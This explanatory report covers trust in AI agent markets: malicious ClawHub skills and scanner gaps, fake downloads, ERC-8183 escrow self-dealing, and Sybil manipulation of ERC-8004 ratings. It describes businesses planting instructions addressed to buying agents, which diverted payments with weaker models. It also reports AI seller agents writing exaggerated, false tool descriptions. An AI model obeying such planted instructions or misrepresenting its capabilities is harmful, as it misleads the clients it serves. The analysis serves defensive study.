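Agents can also get new abilities from skills, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Maria could publish a skill that tells an agent how to check each term in a manual before translating it. ClawHub is the public skill marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June.

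Criminals soon found ClawHub. The security firm Koi Research examined 2,857 of its skills and found that 341, about 12 percent, were malicious. The firm later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the skills tricked users into installing malware, while others stole passwords or gave an attacker remote control of the computer.

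Koc and colleagues, from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, studied 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on 31 May, each checked by three scanners. VirusTotal combines about 70 antivirus and reputation services, a static analyser looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector is designed to assess what the instructions would lead an agent to do. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69 percent of cases. Of the skills that were flagged at all, 81.9 percent were flagged by only one scanner.

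VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's final verdict called "malicious", while SkillSpector had flagged only 14. Koc and colleagues say this is because VirusTotal looks for known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power. However, the final verdict comes from a language model that sees the scanners' results, so VirusTotal may match the verdict more often partly because the model relied on it.

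Xiong and Zhang avoided this circularity by having two reviewers with experience in software security judge 180 skills without seeing the scanner results. The reviewers decided that 69 had a problem that called for human review. These 69 were not necessarily malicious, since the problem could be careless handling of private data. The table compares ClawHub's three scanners with the reviewers' judgements, and includes the result for Cisco's scanner from the test with tampered servers. If a scanner flagged items at random, its two percentages would be about equal.

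| Scanner | Real problems it flagged | Sound items it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's language-model scanner | 61% | 19% |
| ClawHub's static analyser | 22% | 5% |
| VirusTotal, on ClawHub | 25% | 15% |
| Cisco's scanner, on MCP tool lists | 16% | 16% |

The language-model scanner helps, but it misses almost four in ten problems. Combining all three scanners doesn't solve this, since the reviewers found a problem in about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The ClawHub figures come from a pool of only 276 skills that had complete files and had not changed since March, so the rates for the whole marketplace could be different.

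Scanning is most useful against known malware and careless mistakes, because nobody has disguised them. A determined attacker can run the public scanners on a new skill before uploading it, and keep rewriting the skill until the scanners find nothing. This may take an afternoon, and the attacker then gets the same clean result as Maria.

### What downloads and stars are worth

Without a reliable scan, users may rely on popularity. By June 2026, people and programs had downloaded ClawHub skills 62.3 million times. The most popular tenth of skills received 47 percent of those downloads, while half had 515 or fewer. Because 77.9 percent of skills had no stars or comments, new users had little except the download count to judge most skills by.

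A download count is easy to inflate if the marketplace adds one for every request. A script that downloaded a new skill once a minute would push the skill's count past the ClawHub median in less than nine hours. The marketplace can limit the count to one download per account or internet address, but an attacker can get more of both. Unlike the fake translation jobs described earlier, fake downloads don't require any payment. Xiong and Zhang used the counts as reported, so their figures don't show how many ClawHub downloads were fake.

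Counts can be too high even when nobody has faked them. Corelight's workstation had built the same release of one server 19 times, and a counter that treats each build as a new user could have recorded this one user as 19. At best, a high count rules out a skill that somebody has just uploaded and not promoted.

GitHub stars are not a much better guide to security. Kraishan found essentially no correlation between a server's stars and the number of weaknesses in its code. Among projects of similar size and age, more popular servers had fewer serious findings, but popular projects also tend to be larger, which leaves more room for mistakes. Serious findings appeared in 7.5 percent of servers in the most popular tenth, the best group, and 18.6 percent in the second-least popular tenth, the worst. Choosing only from the most popular tenth would help somewhat, but between those two groups the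 number of stars was of little use.

Written comments from users might be harder to fake convincingly and would at least show what went wrong. In March, Xiong and Zhang could still download the comments on ClawHub skills. By June the site showed only the number of comments.

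## How do agent marketplaces select, pay and exclude agents?

ClawHub skills are free to download, so faking a skill's popularity costs nothing. In a marketplace, each job comes with a payment, which should make a false history more expensive to create. The manufacturer's purchasing agent could use a marketplace to find a translator and to hold the 30 dollars until the manual is finished. Ideally, the marketplace would already have excluded translators who cheat. How far the agent can rely on the marketplace depends on who runs it and who can join.

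### Company-run and open marketplaces

In a company-run marketplace, such as the agent sections of the AWS and Google Cloud marketplaces, the owner decides which sellers to admit. According to *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), owners of central platforms can usually suspend a seller, keep its history, and ask for business documents or a verified payment method. If such an owner expelled the translator, its operator might need a new company and bank account to return.

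An open marketplace admits anyone with a blockchain wallet. A program usually holds the payment in escrow until the work is done, and a public ledger records the jobs. The table lists four of these marketplaces.

| Marketplace | How it works | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Escrow, with an evaluator who approves the work | 1,176 listed suppliers |
| Olas | A registry of services backed by deposits | 3.4 million paid requests, 88 suppliers delivering work |
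| Masumi | Escrow on the Cardano blockchain | 187 live agents on Cardano, and 29,784 escrows since June 2025 |
| x402 Bazaar | A catalogue of services that agents pay directly | 25,411 listings in June 2026 |

The first three sizes come from the live counters of ASPERN, a data service whose Cardano figures cover the whole blockchain. ASPERN has also counted 412,718 jobs between agents on Base, a low-cost blockchain, and about $1.0 million in total payments between agents. If both figures cover the same jobs, the average job cost about $2.40.

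Coinbase's Bazaar is much smaller than its catalogue suggests. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that two websites had generated 77 percent of its listings on Base. The 25,163 Base listings led to only 811 payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned 10 dollars or more. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, only 474 replied with a request for payment. These figures suggest little vetting, although Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, class the Bazaar as a curated registry of vetted providers.

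### One job through ERC-8183

ERC-8183 is a draft Ethereum standard for escrow, whose authors include developers at Virtuals. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, proposed it in February 2026. It gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. The manual would go through it like this:

1. The purchasing agent, as the client, creates a job with a description, a deadline and the addresses of the translator and the evaluator.
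2. The two sides agree on 30 dollars, and the client pays this into the contract. It can't take the money back on its own before the deadline.
3. The translator submits a reference to the finished work, such as a digital fingerprint of the file. The translation itself stays off the blockchain.
4. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the translator, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the client. If the evaluator has done nothing by the deadline, anyone can trigger the refund.

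The evaluator's decision cannot be appealed, and Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject any work. They also allow the client to be its own evaluator, so a purchasing agent that already had the Portuguese file could reject it, recover the 30 dollars and print the manual anyway.

In *SoK*, a survey of agent commerce, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out that neither ERC-8183 nor Virtuals' ACP assures an honest provider of payment if the evaluator refuses. The client is also at risk, because the escrow can work as designed and still pay for a terrible translation. None of the 12 systems and standards they examined, some of which only handle payments, fully ensured that approved work met the agreed requirements. Seven ensured this under extra assumptions, and five did not ensure it at all.

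The sample code published with ERC-8183 also gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. The contract pays the evaluator a percentage of the price for approving the work and nothing for rejecting it.

### One owner in all three roles

ERC-8183 does not require the client, provider and evaluator to be different parties. Suppose the translator's operator opens a wallet for each role. The client wallet hires the translator, the translator submits a meaningless string of characters, and the evaluator wallet approves it. The 30 dollars stays with the operator, but the ledger records a completed job. Repeating this 212 times gives the translator a flawless history without any translation work.

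The operator pays only fees, because it can reuse the same money for each job. If the marketplace takes 5 percent, the fees for 212 jobs at $30 each come to $318. At one cent per job, they come to 11 cents. Each job also needs about five blockchain entries. If each entry cost a quarter of a cent, the same as an x402 payment on Base, the whole history would cost about three dollars. The text of the standard forbids funding a job with a price of zero, but the sample code lets such a job run all the way to approval, and the marketplace then gets no fee.

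Crapis and colleagues recommend that marketplaces report each completed job to ERC-8004 as a good mark for the provider and, optionally, for the evaluator. The operator's fake evaluator would then build up a good record, which undermines their advice to use reputation as a safeguard against bad evaluators.

A sensible client would give little weight to one-cent jobs or to a provider with only one customer. The operator would then need something closer to the $318 version, with more client wallets, which is still cheap for someone hoping to steal a large advance.

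Payment records show circular trade on a large scale. Ling and colleagues studied 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days, up to June 2026. They could prove that 21.2 percent were fictitious, because the payer and the seller were the same wallet or the money never left a closed group of wallets. Three wallets paid themselves a total of 27 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other.

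Another 63.8 percent of the payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. In one group, 337 wallets with the same funder made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98 percent of the money to the funder. Ling and colleagues don't call all of these payments fake, because a legitimate company that holds money for its users' agents can leave similar traces. The network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000. Facilitators, the services that submit x402 payments to the blockchain, paid these fees instead of the agents. The figures show that a few operators can fake business on a huge scale when it is this cheap, but they don't measure how common fake ERC-8183 jobs are, because these payments don't involve an evaluator.

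One remedy is to stop clients from choosing their evaluators. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion on the forum Ethereum Magicians proposed picking evaluators semi-randomly from those who had put down a deposit, with better odds for larger deposits. The operator's fake evaluator would then rarely be assigned to review the operator's own jobs. But the operator could still hire its own translator for real translations easy enough that any honest evaluator would approve them. The translator's history would be evidence that it can do easy work, but not that anyone else had wanted to hire it.

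Another remedy is to limit how many clients one person can pose as. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* describes a blockchain where a job can require its client and evaluator to be verified humans. The operator would then have to recruit real people to act as clients, which costs more than opening wallets.

### Why a one-dollar evaluator can't check one-cent jobs

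Most agent payments are too small to justify paying an evaluator. Ramji and colleagues collected data on 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026 and found a median of one cent. They estimate that the fees and minimum charges of ERC-8183 evaluators come to about a dollar, so even a perfect evaluator would cost about 100 times the typical payment it protects.

Charging a percentage doesn't help with very small jobs, because five percent of one cent is a twentieth of a cent, less than the network fee for a single entry on Base. One evaluator project in the *ERC-8183* discussion replaced percentages with a fixed fee per evaluation for small jobs. The fixed fee makes sense for the evaluator but makes the smallest jobs even less attractive to clients.

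A client could bundle 1,000 one-cent requests into one 10-dollar job, so that a one-dollar evaluation would add only 10 percent to the cost. The evaluator would have to check 1,000 results for one dollar, which could work if a program can do the checking, for instance by confirming that each reply contains a price in the right format. For the 30-dollar manual, a one-dollar evaluation adds only about 3 percent and is well worth paying for if the evaluator can read Portuguese.

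### How buying agents choose a seller

Without an evaluator, the buying agent has to choose well in the first place. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested this in a simulated market with no ratings. In the larger version, 100 AI agents shopped for invented customers among 300 invented businesses, which also had AI agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and contractors in another. Each buying agent searched a directory, exchanged messages with businesses, received offers and paid. A purchase was worth nothing if it lacked even one item or feature the customer needed, so the aim was to find the cheapest complete match.

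The buyers used models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller open models. When the directory returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When it returned 100 results instead of three, the buyers made worse choices, and the customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 percent with Sonnet 4.

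Every model strongly preferred the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never taking the third. Even in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, the split was 60 percent to 13 percent. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market, the translator would gain more from replying faster than from translating better.

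The researchers also let some businesses manipulate their descriptions by inventing awards, claiming 50,000 satisfied customers, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or inserting instructions addressed to the buying agent. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the most aggressive instructions had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, inserted instructions often diverted all payments to the manipulative business.

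No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly on newer models, but several experiments from 2026 tested related questions. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between New York hotels. Five small models took the first hotel on the list 88 to 100 percent of the time, whatever it offered, while the other 23 responded to the hotels' features. This is encouraging for stronger models, but they saw all the options at once, so the test doesn't show whether they would wait for a second offer. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) reports that with identical listings, the first-listed tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher when two small GPT-5.4 models did the choosing. Those models also gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found a strong bias towards the first option among AI shoppers.

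*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying of the newer results. The researchers took ten real tools for collecting Amazon data and ten for Instagram data from Apify, a company-run store, and ran each one first to learn which questions it could answer. AI agents then rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds, told only to get their own tool chosen more often. The buyers, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

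All five seller models ended up writing descriptions that promised data the tools usually didn't return. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did about as well as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, copied claims from competing tools until the descriptions were nearly the same. Buyers then chose the first tool on the list 61 to 79 percent of the time, and their success on Amazon questions fell from 89 percent to about 30 percent, close to what random choice would give. The most capable Amazon tool's share of choices fell from 63 percent under the original descriptions to 11 percent.

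Even these strong buyers had no good way to choose between sellers once their descriptions were alike. Tang and colleagues had deliberately hidden the sellers' names and usage counts, which might have helped the buyers choose. In a shorter rerun, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the Gemini sellers much more honest. However, each vendor writes its own agent's instructions and can leave that sentence out.

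### Exclusion and the owner's interests

A marketplace owner may be able to check such claims itself. Tang and colleagues suggest that a platform that can observe its tools running should show each tool's actual output next to its description. This would work well for Amazon prices but less well for the translator, whose output could look complete and still contain the wrong voltage.

A marketplace owner can also deter theft by making expulsion more damaging to the agent. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an agent compares what it can steal now with what it would lose by starting again. Starting again is slow and expensive if the marketplace requires verified identities and payment details, but not if an agent can get a new wallet for free and a history for three dollars.

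But an owner that earns a commission also loses money when it expels a busy seller. ERC-8183 creates the same incentive, because any marketplace fee comes out of completed jobs and never out of refunds. High ratings attract buyers, so an owner may be slow to investigate suspiciously high ones. It has more reason to act against obvious theft, which drives customers away. Bad translations are a harder case because, if nobody at the manufacturer reads Portuguese, the complaint may arrive months after the owner has collected its commission.

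The owner usually also decides the order of the list. Kireyev notes that the order alone would determine 88 to 100 percent of the bookings made by the five models that kept taking the first hotel. An owner could put reliable sellers first or sell the top place.

Open marketplaces still have some of these problems, since they often have owners too. In the sample code for ERC-8183, an administrator can replace the whole contract, or raise the fees to 100 percent after a client has paid in. The change would be visible on the ledger, but perhaps too late to help the translator.

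Open markets also quickly fill with low-effort submissions unless something filters them, according to an operator in the *ERC-8183* discussion who had run a similar system since December 2025. That operator admits agents to jobs by a trust score based on completion rate, timing and signs of identity, but concedes that each of these is easy to game on its own. Such a filter can exclude honest newcomers because they have no history, and dishonest participants can get past it by buying one.

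The choice between open entry and a marketplace run by an owner depends on how soon the buyer can notice a bad result. Open entry does little harm when an agent pays a cent for a share price, because the agent can check the price against another source at once. If the price is wrong, it has lost only a cent and can go elsewhere. When a company buys a translation of a safety manual that none of its staff can read, an owner who can trace the translator is much more useful, even if that owner has an interest in protecting its commission.

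## How does the ERC-8004 standard record reputation?

A marketplace usually keeps its own ratings, so a translation agent that moves to another marketplace loses its rating history. In August 2025, Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis and Jordan Ellis proposed ERC-8004, which puts that history on a public blockchain where any marketplace or client can read it.

The standard consists of three smart contracts called registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to its description, and the Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry is meant to hold verdicts from validators. Each blockchain has its own copies of the registries. By 13 May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had counted 173,473 agents and about 155,300 ratings on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base.

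### Registering the translator

Suppose the operator registers the translator on Base. The operator sends a transaction to the Identity Registry, pays the network fee and receives a token with the next free number, say 48,213. The full identifier also includes the blockchain and the registry, because a different agent may have the same number on Ethereum. Whoever holds the token owns the agent's entry, and can sell it or authorise other addresses to manage it.

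The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and a list of services, such as the address of its A2A card. The link can contain the whole file, which puts the file on the blockchain too. Xiong and colleagues found such links for 81 percent of agents on BNB Smart Chain and about 29 percent on each of the other two blockchains. If the file is on the operator's website instead, the operator can rewrite the description without leaving a trace in the registry.

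The contract is stricter about the address where the agent receives payments. This starts as the owner's address, and changing it requires a signature from the new wallet. If the token is transferred, the registry clears the payment address. According to CryptoSlate, this is to stop an attacker from keeping an agent's reputation while diverting its income. Anyone paying the agent still has to compare the registered address with the one in the payment request, which software such as t402 can do automatically.

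No one checks whether the description is true, or even whether there is one. Xiong and colleagues found that 53 percent of the agents on Ethereum had never linked to a file. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. A commenter on the Ethereum Magicians forum suggested renaming the standard a "Registry for Service Endpoints and Trust Metadata", since nothing in it defines an agent.

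### One rating

Once the manual is finished, the purchasing agent can rate the translator by calling the giveFeedback function. It sends the translator's number, a value of 97, a decimal count of zero, and the tag "starred", which marks the value as a quality rating from 0 to 100.

The contract stores only whole numbers, so a client also records how many decimal places each value has. In an example from SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, 99.77 percent uptime is recorded as 9977 with two decimals. The same field can hold a response time in milliseconds or an agent's total revenue in dollars.

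The parts of a rating end up in different places:

| Part of the rating | Where it is | What the contract checks |
|---|---|---|
| Client's address | On the blockchain | That this address sent the rating, and does not own or manage the agent |
| Value and decimals | In the contract's storage | That the value is within ±10³⁸, with at most 18 decimals |
| Two optional tags | In the contract's storage | Nothing about their meaning |
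| Service address, link to a report, and the report's digital fingerprint | In the blockchain's event log | Nothing about their truth |
| The report, which can include the task and a proof of payment | Outside the blockchain | Nothing |

People and indexing services can read the event log, but other smart contracts can't, so an escrow contract could look up the value 97 but not the link to the proof of payment. The report's fingerprint would reveal any later change to it but can't keep it online. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) warns that reports at ordinary web addresses may disappear or change.

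The client can later revoke its rating, which marks the entry as withdrawn but leaves it visible. Anyone can attach a response to a rating. For example, the translator could post evidence of a refund under a complaint but could not remove the complaint.

### From ratings to a score

The contract calculates an agent's average rating on request rather than storing an overall score. A client calls getSummary with the agent's number, a list of reviewers and, optionally, one or two tags. The function returns the number of matching ratings and their average, excluding any that reviewers have revoked.

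Suppose the purchasing agent trusts three translation agencies, whose "starred" ratings for the translator are 100, 90 and 80. The function returns a count of 3 and an average of 90. If one agency has also recorded a response time of 560 milliseconds and the purchasing agent omits the tag, the average becomes 207.5.

The October 2025 draft made the list of reviewers optional. The deployed contract rejects an empty list, which is meant to make callers think about whom they trust. But a manufacturer that has never bought a translation may not know any reviewers. Its agent can bypass the safeguard by copying every reviewer's address from the public log and passing them all to the function.

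A single hostile reviewer on that list can then ruin the average. The translator's 212 ratings average 97, so they total 20,564. One more rating of −20,564 brings the average to zero. The contract accepts this number because some legitimate measurements, such as a trading agent's losses, are negative.

Specifying a tag helps only if everyone uses it the same way. Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings with the tag "review" on Ethereum. Half were 4 or lower and a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some clients rated out of 5 and others out of 100. They recommend a shared list that gives each tag a unit and a range, which the contract would enforce. They would also replace the average with a more robust measure such as the median, since an attacker would have to supply about half of the ratings to control it fully.

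### Who may leave a rating?

The rule about who may rate an agent changed twice before launch.

| Version | Who may rate | What they may write | Where the rating is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 draft | A registered client that the agent has approved | An optional whole number | In a file that the client publishes |
| October 2025 draft | Any client with the agent's signed permission | A score from 0 to 100 | In the contract |
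| Deployed version, January 2026 | Any address that doesn't own or manage the agent | Almost any number | In the contract |

In Ethereum's August draft, the translator would approve the purchasing agent as a reviewer when accepting the job, and the blockchain would record only this approval. Developers who had built a trial version asked for a way to withdraw approvals, for instance if the relationship with a client deteriorated. The authors replied on the Ethereum Magicians forum that they had left this out on purpose, because an agent would have a reason to withdraw its approval after every bad rating.

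The authors had kept the ratings themselves off the blockchain because they expected clients to combine many ratings and weight them by reviewer, which is hard to do in a smart contract. Several developers objected. One wanted an Ethereum contract to release escrow automatically once an agreed check succeeded, which is possible only if the contract can read the result.

Ethereum's October draft stored the scores in the contract and replaced the approval with a signed permission that named the client, set an expiry date and limited how many ratings the client could give. Clients no longer had to register.

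Under the draft, an agent was supposed to sign the permission for a client's rating when it accepted the task, but the contract checked only that a valid permission came with the rating. Suppose the translator has completed jobs for 100 clients, 60 of whom would rate it 100 and 40 of whom would rate it 0. Its average would be 60 if they all left ratings, but 100 if the operator held back each permission until the client seemed happy. The operator could also set permissions to expire after a week, long before anyone at the manufacturer discovers a wrong voltage in the manual.

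The deployed version removes the permission, so all 40 unhappy clients can complain. But the operator can now open 200 new wallets and give itself 200 ratings of 100, which raises the average from 60 to about 87. The rule against rating one's own agent doesn't prevent this, because it applies to addresses, not the people who control them. At the median fee that Xiong and colleagues measured on Base, the 200 ratings would cost about 54 cents. A rival could spend the same amount to add 200 zeros and lower the average from 60 to 20.

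Signed permissions would have made the rival's attack much harder, since the rival would first have had to hire the translator. But they would not have stopped the operator, who could sign permissions for its own wallets. The October draft acknowledged that permissions only partly prevented spam.

ERC-8004's developers don't seem to have explained publicly why they stopped requiring an agent's permission for feedback. A commenter on the Ethereum forum had urged them to drop the requirement, arguing that it didn't solve the Sybil problem and "merely inhibits feedback". The change lets a monitoring company test agents and publish the results without their permission. SATI expects such companies to report regularly on whether agents are reachable and how often requests succeed.

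Letting anyone post ratings seems the better way to collect evidence, because a careful client can ignore a false rating but can't see a complaint that the agent never allowed to be posted. However, the plain average is then worthless to a client who can't tell real reviewers from fake ones, and Xiong and colleagues found signs of coordinated fake reviewers on all three blockchains. A possible compromise would be to accept ratings from anyone who had paid the agent, without requiring its permission. The deployed standard has an optional field for proof of payment, but the contract doesn't check the proof.

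### What the authors left to others

The standard is minimal partly because its designers expected other services to turn the raw ratings into useful scores, and partly because of cost. In a forum discussion about storing more data, one participant estimated that adding three fields to each entry would raise the Ethereum fee from 3 cents to about 6.

Participants also asked for deposits that agents would forfeit for bad work. One participant replied on the forum that a deposit gives little security without a way to settle disputes, and that no single arrangement would suit every kind of agent. Another proposed a separate register of incidents, and was told that bad ratings and failed validations already covered them. An AI developer pointed out that an agent's identity does not show which language model it uses. The answer was that validators could check the model where it mattered and clients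 could otherwise rely on reputation, although that leaves them exposed to model swapping.

The security notes in the two drafts cover spam, Sybil attacks and agents that falsely advertise their abilities, but not whitewashing, identity resale or build-then-betray. Whitewashing is particularly easy because a new registration costs only a network fee. An operator with a bad record on Base can also start again on Ethereum, where the Reputation Registry has no record of the complaints. The registration file can list an agent's other identities, but the operator fills it in and can leave out any with bad records.

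Quicknode, a company that provides access to blockchains, runs one of the services that calculate scores. Its explorer leaves out values outside 0 to 100 and tags that don't represent a score. It also counts distinct clients and gives less weight to wallets with little history. The lower weight would reduce the effect of 200 wallets opened yesterday, but an attacker could prepare the wallets months ahead.

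Quicknode also lowers an agent's reliability score if clients have revoked many of the ratings they gave it. This might catch an agent that pressures clients to withdraw complaints, but it might also let a rival harm an honest translator by repeatedly posting and revoking ratings, paying two network fees each time.

Another service, Helixa, uses its own formula for agents on Base, so a translator could have a good score on one service and a poor one on the other. A client that relies on either service is trusting a company, much as it would in an ordinary marketplace. But here the company can't delete the original ratings, and a competitor can download them and calculate a different score.

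### The Validation Registry

To have a translation checked, the translator's owner, or an address the owner has authorised, would send the Validation Registry a request that names a validator and links to the manual and the translation. The validator would reply with a number from 0 to 100 and, optionally, a tag and a link to its evidence. It could update the reply later. The registry would store the number, the tag and the validator's address.

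The agent chooses both the validator and the jobs to be checked. Its operator could name a second wallet of its own as the validator and have it give every translation a score of 100. The contract would confirm only that the reply came from the named address. ERC-8004 leaves any penalty for a false verdict to the validator's own rules. As with ratings, a client can ask for an average that includes only certain validators, but it has to know which ones to trust.

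The number also doesn't show what the validator did. A 100 could mean that the validator reran the whole job or that it asked a language model for an opinion. In June 2026, the operator of a validator that judges whether proposed actions are sound suggested on the Ethereum forum that everyone use a shared set of tags to identify the type of check. In the same month, other developers published a draft extension that would let a group of validators reply together, for example by majority vote. This would make it harder for one corrupt validator to decide the result, unless the agent had picked a group it controlled.

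The official Validation Registry was not part of the January launch. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) reported that it ran only on test networks, where tokens have no real value, while a working group finished the procedure for evidence from secure hardware. Xiong and colleagues found no deployment on a main network up to 13 May. The official list of contracts gained addresses for the 0G blockchain in June, but 0G Labs (2026) named only the Identity and Reputation Registries when announcing the addition in July. The Validation Registry therefore still appeared unavailable for real transactions in mid-July.

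Some developers have built validators for ERC-8004. AgentChain, which settles disputes over computing jobs, connected its system to a test version and described the result on the Ethereum forum. If a watcher challenges a job, both sides risk a deposit. AgentChain's contract then records 100 if the agent wins and 0 if it loses, and posts a matching rating to the Reputation Registry. That rating would be based on a resolved dispute, but the getSummary function would give it no more weight than a rating from a new wallet.

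## Have the ERC-8004 reputation scores been manipulated?

Groups of wallets that appear to act together wrote most of the ratings in ERC-8004. Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's wallet and used this to flag about 59 percent of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 74 percent on Ethereum and 91 percent on Base as likely Sybils. Such groups make the average score useless to a client, whatever their purpose. It is less clear how many meant to deceive anyone, because a company that monitors agents from several wallets can leave the same traces.

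The study covers every registration and rating on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. Base had 122,798 of the 155,300 ratings, BNB Smart Chain had 29,444 and Ethereum had 3,058. Four-fifths of the 173,473 agents had no rating. On each blockchain, at most 15 percent of agents had a valid file that listed a service, but reviewers rated many of the others. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file describing what they did or how to reach them.

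### Ratings without evidence

Xiong and colleagues found that 98.7 percent of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3 percent on Base and 100 percent on BNB Smart Chain included neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. The jobs may still have happened, since such evidence is optional and honest clients may omit it.

So the researchers also searched the payment history of every reviewer on Base. They found that 93.8 percent had never sent anyone a payment of the kind x402 uses. Those reviewers wrote 94.9 percent of the ratings. Some could still be honest, because a client might pay from one wallet and rate from another, or test a free service. But someone who reads only the score can't tell these clients from reviewers who never used the agent.

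### How many false ratings does it take?

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, so that they add up to nm. One more rating of x changes the average to (nm + x) / (n + 1). To bring the average to a target t, an attacker sets this equal to t and solves for x:

x = (n + 1)t − nm

If an agent has ten ratings that average 80, one more rating of 190 raises the average to 90 (11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190), and the contract accepts that value. By the same formula, a single rating of −20,564 would reduce the translator's average from 97 to zero.

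Collecting more honest ratings does little to protect an agent's average from a single false one. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. The size of the false rating needed grows in proportion to the number of honest ratings, but the contract allows values up to 10³⁸ in magnitude. An agent would therefore need roughly 10³⁶ ratings before a single false one could no longer bring its average to zero.

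A scoring service can block this trick by ignoring values outside 0 to 100, as Quicknode's explorer does. The attacker then needs several ratings. After k ratings of 100, the average is (nm + 100k) / (n + k). For this to reach t, nm + 100k must be at least nt + kt, which rearranges to:

k ≥ n(t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

For the agent with ten ratings averaging 80, the attacker needs 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 more ratings of 100 to raise the average to 90. Reaching 99 would take 190 ratings, which would still cost only about 51 cents at Base's fees.

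Honest ratings now give some protection. If there were 1,000 of them averaging 80, the attacker would have to add another 1,000. They protect less well against a rival who posts zeros, because lowering the average of n ratings from m to t takes only n(m − t) / t zeros. The translator has 212 ratings averaging 97, so 17 zeros, costing less than five cents in total, would bring the average below 90.

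Most real agents have far fewer ratings than the translator. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent needed one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. The median cost, which is only the network fee for one rating, was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

The researchers compare this cost with the earnings of agents on Base that had received at least one payment that was clearly theirs. The median agent had received 70 cents in total, and the average was $16.74. Seventy cents is 259 times the cost of the false rating, but an attacker who changes an agent's score doesn't automatically get the agent's income. True earnings may be higher, since the figures leave out escrow payments and wallets shared by several agents. Still, there seems to have been little to steal from a typical agent in spring 2026.

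Xiong and colleagues did not study whether false scores had caused any losses. Showing that would require finding clients who chose an agent because of its score and then lost money, which the other studies of ERC-8004 data haven't done either. It is also unknown how many clients look at the plain average before hiring an agent.

### Tracing the first funder

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay the fee for posting a rating. If the translator's operator opens 200 wallets, it has to fund each one, and the easiest way is to send the currency from a wallet it already has. The ledger records these transfers permanently.

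Xiong and colleagues identified the first wallet to send currency to each reviewer, and then traced that wallet's first funder. If wallet A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C both belong to A's group. An operator therefore can't escape the test just by passing money through a chain of its own wallets. They also joined groups across blockchains if the same address had funded reviewers on more than one.

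They then removed every rating by a flagged reviewer and recalculated the scores. The last row of the table covers only agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 74% | 59% | 91% |
| Share of ratings flagged | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 16% | 78% | 87% |
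| Median effect of flagged ratings on the score | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

On Base, removing all the flagged reviewers' ratings leaves only 3,770 of the 28,592 rated agents with any rating.

On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised agents' scores, as expected if operators were promoting their own agents. The effect was largest for agents that a client might actually hire. Among rated agents with a valid file and a listed service, 81 percent had flagged ratings, and these ratings raised the median score by 15.9 points where a comparison was possible.

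The flagged ratings lowered scores on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed them on Base, which doesn't look like successful promotion. However, most of the affected agents on those two blockchains had only flagged ratings, so there was no other score for comparison.

### Could honest reviewers share a funder?

If two strangers each buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets, the test would put them in one group, because the exchange's own wallet is the first funder of both. The same could happen if a sponsor gave new users a few cents for their fees.

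Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but exchanges usually pay out from ordinary wallets, and the researchers don't describe excluding those. Joining groups across blockchains could make the problem worse, because an exchange may use the same address on several of them.

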